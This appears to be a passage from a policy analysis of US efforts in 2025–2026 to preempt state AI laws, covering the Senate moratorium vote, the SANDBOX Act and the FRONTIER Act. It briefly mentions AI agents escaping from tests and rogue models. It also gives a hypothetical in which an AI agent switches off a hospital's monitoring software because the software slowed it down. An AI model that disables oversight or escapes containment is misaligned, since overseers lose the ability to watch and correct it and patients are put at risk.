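| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Exemptions added |
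|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | 10 years | Ban on enforcement | – |
| House, 22 May | 10 years | Ban on enforcement | Laws with criminal penalties |
| Senate, early to mid-June | 10 years | Condition on broadband money, possibly all $42.5 billion | – |
| Senate, after 26 June | 10 years | Condition on the new $500 million | – |
| Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | Condition on the new $500 million | Child safety, performers' likenesses and some consumer laws, within limits |

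The limits on the moratorium were the proposal's weak point. According to the text quoted in Reason, states could enforce "generally applicable" laws on matters such as deceptive practices, child sexual abuse material and a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

At 9:55 that evening, the legal research institute LawAI published *The AI Moratorium*, in which two of its staff, Arnold and Bullock (2025), argued that the proviso would probably defeat the exemptions for the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. The ELVIS Act applies almost exclusively to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that burden disproportionate. A comma before the proviso suggested that the proviso limited every item in the list of exempt laws. They also thought companies could probably sue to stop a state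 from enforcing its law, so even a state with a good case could expect years of litigation.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* interpreted the text more generously. It argued that the category of generally applicable laws was already broad, including civil rights law and product recalls, and that the compromise only named a few more examples. This is a reasonable account of what the drafters intended, but it does not answer the objection about the ELVIS Act, which was written for AI and is hard to describe as general.

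### How the deal collapsed

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, reports that Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's circle, phoned Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June and asked for the first hour of Bannon's programme, *War Room*. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original. He and Bannon spent the day urging listeners to call their senators, and Davis claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts.

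Bannon also spoke to Blackburn, and around 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had changed her mind. She confirmed it two hours later. At about 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, as cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then joined them.

Cruz's remaining hope was a public endorsement from Trump, which might have brought wavering Republicans back. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz said on the Senate floor that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis says he asked Trump's team to stay silent, and Trump did not publicly endorse the compromise.

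The Senate was by then well into a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators may force votes on any number of amendments to a budget bill. Cruz withdrew the compromise and urged his colleagues to support Blackburn's amendment, which they passed shortly after 4 a.m. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, though the chairman of its Energy and Commerce Committee promised to keep working for preemption, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported.

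### How many senators opposed the moratorium

Blackburn's amendment needed 51 votes. The number of senators who had objected before the result was clear is a better estimate of opposition to the moratorium than the final tally.

| Senators | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 47 | 47 |
| Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, who reportedly asked the majority leader to remove the moratorium | 3 | 50 |
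| Kevin Cramer, Ron Johnson and Rick Scott, who had expressed dissatisfaction with it | 3 | 53 |
| Collins and Lisa Murkowski, who cosponsored the amendment on the last night | 2 | 55 |
| Other Republicans who voted to remove it | 44 | 99 |

The six Republicans whom Transformer had listed as objecting by 27 June were therefore enough, with a united Democratic side, to strike the clause by 53 to 47. Two more, Jim Banks and John Curtis, had said they were uncertain. It is safe to assume that Democrats would vote together, because on the same night the Senate rejected two Democratic motions on other subjects by 47 votes to 53 (Congressional Record, 2025).

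The estimate of 53 is uncertain because the six had objected to an earlier version of the moratorium. While Blackburn supported the compromise, opponents could rely on only 49 votes, from the Democratic side, Hawley and Paul. They needed two more from senators who might have accepted a five-year moratorium with a few exemptions. On Monday morning the moratorium's supporters seemed to have the votes. Opposition was probably between 49 and 55 votes, depending on the time and the wording.

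The other 44 Republicans joined once their side had lost. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders used the vote to reunite their senators before the vote on the whole bill. The blog post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes him as saying that the leaders had intended a 100–0 result, so that nobody would mistake it for a real count, and that the opponents' victory had been "really close". Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but Cruz's behaviour fits his account. Cruz voted against his own proposal, and *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him telling the Senate that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

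The leaders' decision to give up on the moratorium mattered more than the size of the majority. Opponents had worried that even if they won the vote on the amendment, Majority Leader John Thune would restore the moratorium in a final package of changes, which usually passes on party lines. A narrow win might have been reversed within hours.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, and his reasons are also unclear. He had just announced his retirement, which he said left him free "to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* claims that he was voting against all amendments on principle. The Congressional Record gives this some support, since earlier in the session he had dismissed a motion on tax cuts for billionaires as one of the "gimmicks" senators use to get a show vote. But he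 did not say that about the AI amendment, and he may have preferred to keep the moratorium.

### The reasons opponents gave

Opponents of the moratorium included Republican governors, trade unions, churches and parents whose children had died after being harmed online. The table sorts the public reasons given by nine officials or groups of officials in elected or legal office, several of whom gave more than one.

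| Reason | Who gave it | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Blackburn, Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey; Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida; Texas state senator Angela Paxton | State laws protecting children online |
| Artists' rights | Blackburn | Imitation of performers' voices and likenesses |
| Consumer protection | Cantwell; a group of 40 attorneys general | Robocalls, deepfakes, phone scams, rent-setting software |
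| States' rights | 17 Republican governors; Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene; DeSantis; a working group of state legislators | Losing the power to protect residents |
| Catastrophic risk | Greene | "Skynet", and abilities that AI might acquire within ten years |

Catastrophic risk therefore appears once among the nine, and none of the three senators mentioned it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor, she complained that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI imitations while the states had succeeded.

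Cantwell's official account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, refers to consumer protection throughout and traces her campaign to early June, when she held an online discussion about harm to consumers with Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Markey said the vote showed that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to benefit technology billionaires, according to The Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium*.

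State officials mostly defended laws they had already passed. The governors wrote that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. Paxton, a former teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that Texas had just passed a law on children and AI and that its legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years. She otherwise wanted Texas to stay lightly regulated. A legislator with these views could support the next attempt at a moratorium if it exempted the Texas law.

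Even organisations that could have raised catastrophic risk usually emphasised other concerns. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) listed threats to children, elections, jobs and the environment, among others, but did not mention the danger of AI escaping control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) did name two frontier-safety measures that a moratorium would block, the RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophes. Its paper then concentrated on five broader policy areas, beginning with consumer protection.

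This made good tactical sense, because a group trying to defeat a bill can use any objection that wins a vote, and Republican senators already cared about children and federalism. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, whose author worries mainly about existential risk, defends the groups on these grounds. The author found that almost nobody except the podcaster Joe Rogan had voiced that worry aloud, but presumed that it had influenced people in the background. It may have influenced the groups, but there is no evidence beyond this presumption that it influenced the senators.

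### Marjorie Taylor Greene's objection in the House

Greene, the only one of the nine to mention the danger from AI itself, had voted for the budget bill in May. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. If she had voted no, the bill would have failed 214 to 215.

Fox News' *Marjorie Taylor Greene warns GOP members opposing DOGE cuts* quotes most of Greene's post. She called the moratorium "a violation of state rights" and said Congress should be reducing federal power. She also said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, that even the experts admitted this, and that giving it "free rein" was potentially dangerous. She made her remark about Skynet later that month.

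The post makes Greene's worry look more considered than the film reference alone does. On the first day of her campaign against the moratorium, she raised AI's unpredictable abilities, which are part of the advocates' case. But she used them to argue that states should keep their powers, and did not ask for any limit on AI companies. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the moratorium as vital for national security. *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) described the dispute as one between national security and states' rights.

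Greene promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium in it. House leaders had to take this seriously because their majority was so small. The House passed the final version by 218 to 214. If Greene alone had switched to no, it would still have passed by 217 to 215, but a second defector would have produced a tie and defeated it. Members of the House Freedom Caucus had also criticised the moratorium, so a second defector was quite possible.

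### What the safety groups contributed

The groups most concerned with advanced AI worked hard against the moratorium. The Future of Life Institute lobbied senators. Encode, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped build the coalition, and LawAI supplied the legal argument against the compromise. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, several advocacy groups passed LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. In Transformer's view, Blackburn might not have changed her mind without these efforts.

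Anthropic also opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times and argued that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The company's lobbying reportedly annoyed the White House, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

Others credited the populist right. Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Van Beek agreed that events had "basically" gone as the two men described. Lobbyists rarely credit someone else with their own side's victory, which makes his testimony more believable, but his institute also had reason to flatter Bannon, who signed its Statement on Superintelligence that October. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Cruz blamed "outside interests", and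 Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* lists some of those he named: China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader, and transgender and "radical left-wing" groups. Neither AI safety groups nor the Republican governors are on that list.

The moratorium would probably have failed even without the safety groups. Governors, attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators had their own reasons to fight it, and Democrats were united against it. LawAI quickly found the flaw in the exemptions, but others were making the same objection by Monday. Cantwell said the compromise did nothing to protect children, and Public Citizen called its exemptions meaningless. Bannon's audience was also calling Blackburn's office, so she would still have had strong grounds to withdraw from the compromise.

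That judgment could easily be wrong, because the margin was thin. If opponents had only 49 reliable votes on Monday morning, anything that helped to move Blackburn could have been decisive, and an analysis available on Sunday night would have been more useful than a better one on Tuesday. Davis was already calling the compromise worse than the original at 8 a.m. on Monday, ten hours after LawAI published its analysis, but nobody has said whether he had read it.

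Either way, the groups' success is weak evidence that the extinction argument had reached the Senate. Their most important contribution was an argument about how a court would read a proviso on child safety and performers' voices, and a senator could act on that argument without having heard of superintelligence.

### Motive and the roll call

The operative text of the amendment, according to the U.S. Senate document, was "Strike section 40012." Senators who wanted to protect children, the states or humanity all had to vote for the same text, as did senators who supported the moratorium but wanted the voting to end. Blumenthal, Hawley, Murphy and Sanders, who all raised broader worries about AI that year, voted the same way as Cruz. We therefore can't tell from the 99 votes in favor which senators feared losing control of AI.

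Blackburn's conduct over the weekend reveals more about her motives than her vote does. The compromise she accepted on Sunday had exemptions for children and performers but none for laws on frontier models, so a state that took the money would have had to give up any such law for five years. She withdrew when the exemptions she had negotiated appeared unworkable. Together, these choices are very strong evidence that she was prepared to trade away frontier-safety laws to save the others. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* criticises her for focusing on the wrong threats.

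Transformer's writer thought the moratorium would probably have passed if it had covered only laws like SB 1047, and called the result a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety. No one can test the first claim directly, and some Republicans would have objected to any loss of state power. But the compromise came fairly close to such a bill, and it seemed to have enough votes until people doubted that it protected children and singers.

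## Ted Cruz's programme and the renewed push to override state laws

The Senate voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from one bill, and the moratorium's supporters soon began looking for another. On 10 September Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released his programme for AI policy. Six days later he said the moratorium was "not at all dead", as Whitford (2025) reported in *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’*. Cruz's committee held the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, so his preference for fewer rules helped determine what other senators could vote on.

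### The argument for light regulation

R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* lists the five headings of Cruz's framework: innovation and growth, free speech, preventing a patchwork of state rules, stopping harmful uses of AI, and defending human dignity. According to Roll Call (2025), the harmful uses include impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual images of children, and the dignity heading covers bioethics and AI-driven eugenics. None of the headings mentions loss of control.

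Cruz's first reason is competition with China. In an op-ed that September, *Will AI's Future be American?*, he described a Chinese plan to bring AI into 90% of the country's economy by 2030. He argued that the leading country would spread its values through AI, so a Chinese victory would mean surveillance and coercion. This is a good reason to care who leads but a weaker one for dropping any particular rule, since a few weeks of testing would hardly decide the race. His argument also depends on the winner being able to direct what it has built, which the advocates dispute.

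Cruz argues from the history of the internet, which President Clinton and Congress chose to regulate lightly in the 1990s. In remarks collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He credits technology and the boom in shale oil and gas, so even on his account internet policy explains only part of the gap. The precedent is also reassuring only if people can mostly repair AI's worst failures afterwards, as they could the internet's.

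Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who seems to have originated the moratorium, made the fullest case for it to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He wanted AI to be "born free", as personal computing and the internet largely were. He warned that European regulation and state laws were squeezing American developers, and counted over 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats.

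Under Thierer's "learning period", states could still pass rules that treated all technologies alike, provided they did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI. Courts and agencies would deal with harm through existing law on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. He cited as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from singling out online commerce for taxes, and a 2004 law that protected the new business of human spaceflight from heavy regulation.

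Congress has delayed regulation before, but neither precedent is close to frontier AI. A state can refund a tax, and a private spacecraft that fails mainly endangers the people aboard. A learning period makes sense when early mistakes are small enough to learn from. The extinction argument is that an early mistake with AI might be too large for that, and Thierer does not discuss this argument in his testimony. In the endnotes, he does cite two studies of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, one of them from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded much research on AI catastrophe. Thierer uses these studies to show what regulation might cost. He considers only the benefit of such powerful AI, though a technology capable of transforming the economy might also be hard to control.

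His example of the entrepreneur works better against some state laws than others. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act, for example, would not have covered someone starting a company in a dorm room. It applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The argument is stronger against laws on everyday software, where states can impose requirements that are hard to reconcile. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

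Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of what 50 sets of rules cost. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, so Thierer's figure of a thousand bills also overstates the number of rules a company would face.

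Some Democrats also preferred light regulation. Thierer's notes list eight California Democrats who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 about SB 1047, the frontier-safety bill that Newsom later vetoed. Ten months after the letter, one of them, Ro Khanna, asked witnesses at the House hearing on China whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk AI.

### Cruz's answer to the extinction argument

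Cruz had heard the extinction argument before the 2025 campaign and rejected it. In a 2024 speech, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical" and said nobody had seen such damage. He accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the danger, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the result because it protected them from smaller competitors.

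AI had indeed caused no catastrophe, but this proves little about extinction, which is always theoretical until it happens. The accusation about motives deserves more attention, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. But at a hearing Cruz chaired the following May, Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all agreed with him that heavy European-style regulation would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. This is evidence against the accusation, because companies stoking fear to get strict rules could have asked for them there. The accusation also doesn't explain why academics and non-profit groups with no AI products to sell make the same argument about extinction.

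On his podcast earlier in 2025, Cruz asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk put the chance at 10% to 20% within ten years. Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* took this to mean that he thought the risk worth taking to beat China. Cruz was joking, but the joke fits his programme. His preference makes sense only if someone can control the robots, because an uncontrollable machine would be no safer for having been built in the United States.

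Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Cruz believed that there was no perfect choice but that America had to beat China. In June 2025 Steinhauser's group was preparing advertisements for conservative audiences about past warnings, including Cruz's, that AI could gain superhuman abilities and "go rogue", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Cruz understood the argument well enough to repeat it, but it did not change his policy, so a count of politicians who have mentioned rogue AI would include the chairman who did most to oppose AI regulation.

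### How a SANDBOX waiver would work

Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 10 September without cosponsors. It would create a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hinder an AI product. These rules include agencies' guidance and regulations, even regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write.

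Any person or company under federal jurisdiction may apply if it has a US business or plans to set one up soon after the waiver is agreed. The director of the office may also apply on his own initiative, and any company can then ask to use the resulting waiver. An applicant must name each rule it wants lifted and explain the benefits. It must also describe the foreseeable risks, including risks of harm to health and safety, "economic damage" (which the bill limits to physical damage to consumers' property), and unfair or deceptive trade practices.

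Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads hospital records and changes prescriptions, and a health department rule requires a doctor to approve every change. The company applies on 1 March for a waiver from the rule.

The director has 14 days to send the application to the department, so it arrives by 15 March. The department then has 90 days to decide, until 13 June, and may ask for 30 more. If the department misses the deadline, the director must presume it has no objection. Suppose the department takes the extra time and refuses on 13 July because the agent sometimes gets doses wrong. The company appeals to the director a week later. The director has until 18 September to decide whether the company has dealt with the department's concerns, and he can overrule the refusal. The company should then have a written agreement by 2 November, eight months after it applied.

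The waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years, and the director must approve each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement. The company has to tell patients that the product is on trial and may not work as intended. It must also report any harm to a consumer's health, any property damage and any deceptive practice within 72 hours.

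If the agent switched off the hospital's monitoring software because it slowed the agent down, and no patient suffered, the 72-hour duty would not apply. The company would have to report the incident only if it regarded it as adverse or as a new risk, and then only in its next periodic report, which might be almost a year away.

The bill does not mention loss of control. An applicant could raise it voluntarily, but the department has to weigh the benefits against only the three named kinds of risk. The bill also defines a health and safety risk as one "likely to cause" injury, death or serious illness, so a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone might not count.

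Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules he recommended repealing or amending. Members could then introduce a joint resolution to make the changes permanent. If a committee did not act within ten legislative days, the resolution would leave the committee automatically, and senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up. The text does not appear to limit Senate debate on the resolution itself, so opponents might still demand 60 votes for passage. Even so, a proposal to remove a rule would leave committee within a few weeks even if the chairman opposed it, while S. 2938, which would add rules, could sit in Cruz's committee until it lapsed.

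### Objections to the SANDBOX Act

Critics said the bill would let large companies escape rules that protect the public by making favourable deals with the White House. This worry has some basis in the text, since the director can overrule the agency that knows the subject best. The bill does require him to publish the criteria for assessing risk, and it lets people challenge an agency's decision in court. But its list of actions that courts may review omits his decision to overrule an agency, although a court might review it anyway.

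Critics complained that consumers would lose protection. Lawfare replied that the programme could not waive federal statutes, cancel state laws, or take away consumers' right to sue. This is correct, so the bill is less drastic than its critics suggested. But the third heading of Cruz's framework would block many state AI laws, and people who relied on those laws as a safeguard would keep them only if Congress left that part out.

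Cruz told the September hearing that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that conduct that is illegal without AI stays illegal with it. That is true of statutes but not of rules that an agency waives, because a waiver is meant to let an AI company do what the rule forbids.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* defends sandboxes by citing their record. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, and more than 50 countries have used them for financial services. That record is relevant to a bank's lending software but less useful for frontier models, because officials need to be able to stop a trial and might not be able to stop one involving a frontier model.

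The bill would have changed little for frontier models in 2025, because there were hardly any federal rules on them to waive. It would matter more if Congress passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Developers would still have to take part in the testing programme, because the statute would require it, but they could ask to waive the Energy Department's detailed rules for the tests. Cruz says he wants to regulate AI according to evidence instead of fear. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which was waiting in his committee, would gather evidence about loss of control.

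### The attempt through the defence bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House considered attaching preemption to the NDAA, the annual defence bill. Trump called for a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill normally needs votes from both parties, and Democrats had opposed the first moratorium unanimously. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill was not the best place for the measure. The final text omitted preemption but kept the Pentagon committee on AGI.

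Just before this, the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, had argued that the first moratorium failed because its drafters had to fit it to the budget rules, not because nearly every senator opposed it. But the defence bill had no such rules, and the leaders still could not get preemption into it, so opposition to overriding the states was evidently real, though much smaller than 99 votes.

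As in July, fear of extinction did not unite the opponents. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025) began their case in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* with AI companies' energy demand, their use of creators' work, unemployment and psychological harm.

### The December order and its effect on the states

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, a few days after the negotiators released the defence bill. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and withholding federal money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to the part of the federal broadband programme's money not meant for building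 connections. Cruz had tried to use the same programme against the states in June.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state regulation. The order could not do so by itself, but a state legislature might give way to the threat of a lawsuit long before a court ruled. The events of 2026 suggest that much of the order's power came from this threat.

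The best example is Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act faced suits from the Justice Department and from Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notices to the public. EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure was not the only cause. Polis had criticised the original law when he signed it, and Thierer's testimony shows that Polis was asking for a special session to fix it a year before the replacement.

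In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's AI Transparency Act would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have protected whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

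Utah's bill was the kind of frontier-safety law that advocates wanted from states, so its defeat shows that federal opposition could stop such laws even where Republicans supported them. The pressure predates the order. In the summer of 2025, Pluribus News' *Industry, federal pushback foiling state AI regulation efforts* reported that resistance from industry and Washington was increasingly defeating state bills.

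The pressure against state AI laws did not stop Connecticut from enacting one. In 2025, Thierer quoted Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, as worrying about a patchwork of state rules. A year later, Lamont signed a broad AI bill that the technology industry had asked him to veto.

### Preemption and federal policy in 2026

By December 2026 the federal government had tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a White House proposal, an agency statement and a House bill, but Congress had not enacted any override.

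| Date | Measure | How it would limit state law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ban on enforcement, later a condition on broadband money | Removed by the Senate |
| November–December 2025 | Defence bill | Federal preemption | Left out of the final text |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of broadband money | In use |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
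| June 2026 | House draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Three-year preemption | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Claim that federal rules already displace some state laws | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban on certain new duties for developers | Being rewritten |

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen state laws for three years and put existing federal programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze.

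The frontier part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reports. These rules mattered most to people worried about losing control of AI, and they remained negotiable. The bill spares state laws that protect children. Child safety had become too popular to preempt, which fits what happened to the first moratorium when it lost Marsha Blackburn's support over protections for children and performers.

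Unlike the first moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules with federal audits and transparency reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stay in force. According to Lau and colleagues, she was also adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. AI that improves AI is central to the loss-of-control argument, so these additions are better evidence than the audits alone that legislators took up the argument. However, they came after a year of AI agents escaping from tests, and after Democrats had won both chambers.

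The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for companies to police themselves. Outside auditing goes beyond what Trump was asking of AI companies in 2025, but the government cannot enforce the accord.

Cruz returned to the human dignity section of his framework in July, when he and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed an institution to examine the ethics of new technologies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) says that AI could transform "our understanding of what it means to be human". Cruz had come to think that AI raised questions too deep for any existing agency, but the proposed institution would be advisory.

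### Committee power and senators' views

In the summer of 2024, when Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Commerce Committee, it took up several AI bills that Cruz opposed. He also opposed a bill that year from John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who became majority leader in 2025. Thune's bill would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology monitor dangerous AI activity and given the Commerce Department power to enforce rules. Some senior Republicans therefore supported federal oversight, and a different Republican chairman might have given the testing bill a hearing.

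Cruz's control explains why the testing bill got no vote, but not why so few senators signed it, since members don't need a chairman's permission to cosponsor a bill. By June 2026 only Blackburn had joined Hawley and Blumenthal. Some senators may have seen no point in joining a bill that wouldn't advance, but signing carried very little risk, and those who seriously feared losing control of AI had good reason to say so. The low number of sponsors is therefore fair evidence of weak support.

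Cruz also had much more power to block bills than to pass them. Preemption failed twice in 2025, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the president wanted it. These failures suggest that Congress was not simply waiting for instructions to deregulate. Many members were as unwilling to remove state rules as they were to write federal ones.

Cantwell's position changed over the year. In her opening statement at the September 2025 hearing, she discussed energy, data centres, exports and technical standards. On 7 October 2026 she released a framework that lists loss of human control and agents escaping from secure tests among the catastrophic risks that federal standards should cover. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, under the framework auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, and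 a direct line to China would carry warnings when a serious failure threatened either country.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledged the recent incidents with rogue models and liked parts of Senator Cantwell's plan. Its paper *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* praised the plan's use of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are usually voluntary. This may be too hopeful, since standards that a company must meet before release would not be voluntary. But by then the disagreement was about how to manage rogue models, which Cato no longer treated as science fiction.

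Cantwell could become chair again when the new Senate meets in January 2027. If the committee quickly approves a testing bill under Democratic control, that will suggest that Cruz was holding back members who were ready to act. It will not show that they were ready in 2025, because the incidents of 2026 gave them new reasons to act.

### Whether deregulation created its own opposition

The attempt to override state laws united people who had little else in common. By late June 2025 its opponents ranged from state officials of both parties, including Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, to evangelical groups, according to Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*. Without the proposed moratorium, many of them would have had no reason to contact Congress about AI that month, and Marjorie Taylor Greene might never have mentioned Skynet. Safety groups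 also gained allies and a fight they could win, which they would not have had if Congress had done nothing.

Later events are less clear. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary four months after the White House opposed his bill. Defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning, but a local primary depends on many things, and there is no evidence that voters chose him because of AI. The letter from 203 state lawmakers in 2026 had fewer signatories than the one from about 260 the year before, so it doesn't suggest that resistance was growing.

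Some of the demand for regulation predated the deregulatory push. State legislators had introduced their thousand bills before the House voted on the moratorium in May 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal had been asking for licences since 2023. The push united these people in opposition and made AI policy more prominent, but it mostly provoked a defence of the states' power to make laws. Fiefia himself said in the December 2026 debate that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

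In November 2026 George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. All three founders had already sponsored safety bills or spoken about loss of control. Opposition to preemption may have helped them recruit members, but the caucus's plan to investigate malfunctioning AI systems suggests that it formed more in response to the July attack on Hugging Face than to Cruz's proposals.

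## Child safety, jobs and populism as rival explanations

A sceptic can explain most of what Congress did about AI in 2025 without mentioning extinction. Parents had lost children who spent months talking to chatbots. Workers feared for their jobs, and voters in both parties distrusted AI companies. Members who cared about any of this had good reason to oppose the moratorium, attack AI executives and sponsor bills, and they would have done so even if nobody had warned them about superintelligence. On this view, concern about losing control of AI added at most a line to a speech, or a few definitions that an aide wrote into a bill. The reasons senators gave for the 99–1 vote fit this account, as does the press release for S. 2938, which presented a bill about scheming AI as a defence of jobs and freedoms.

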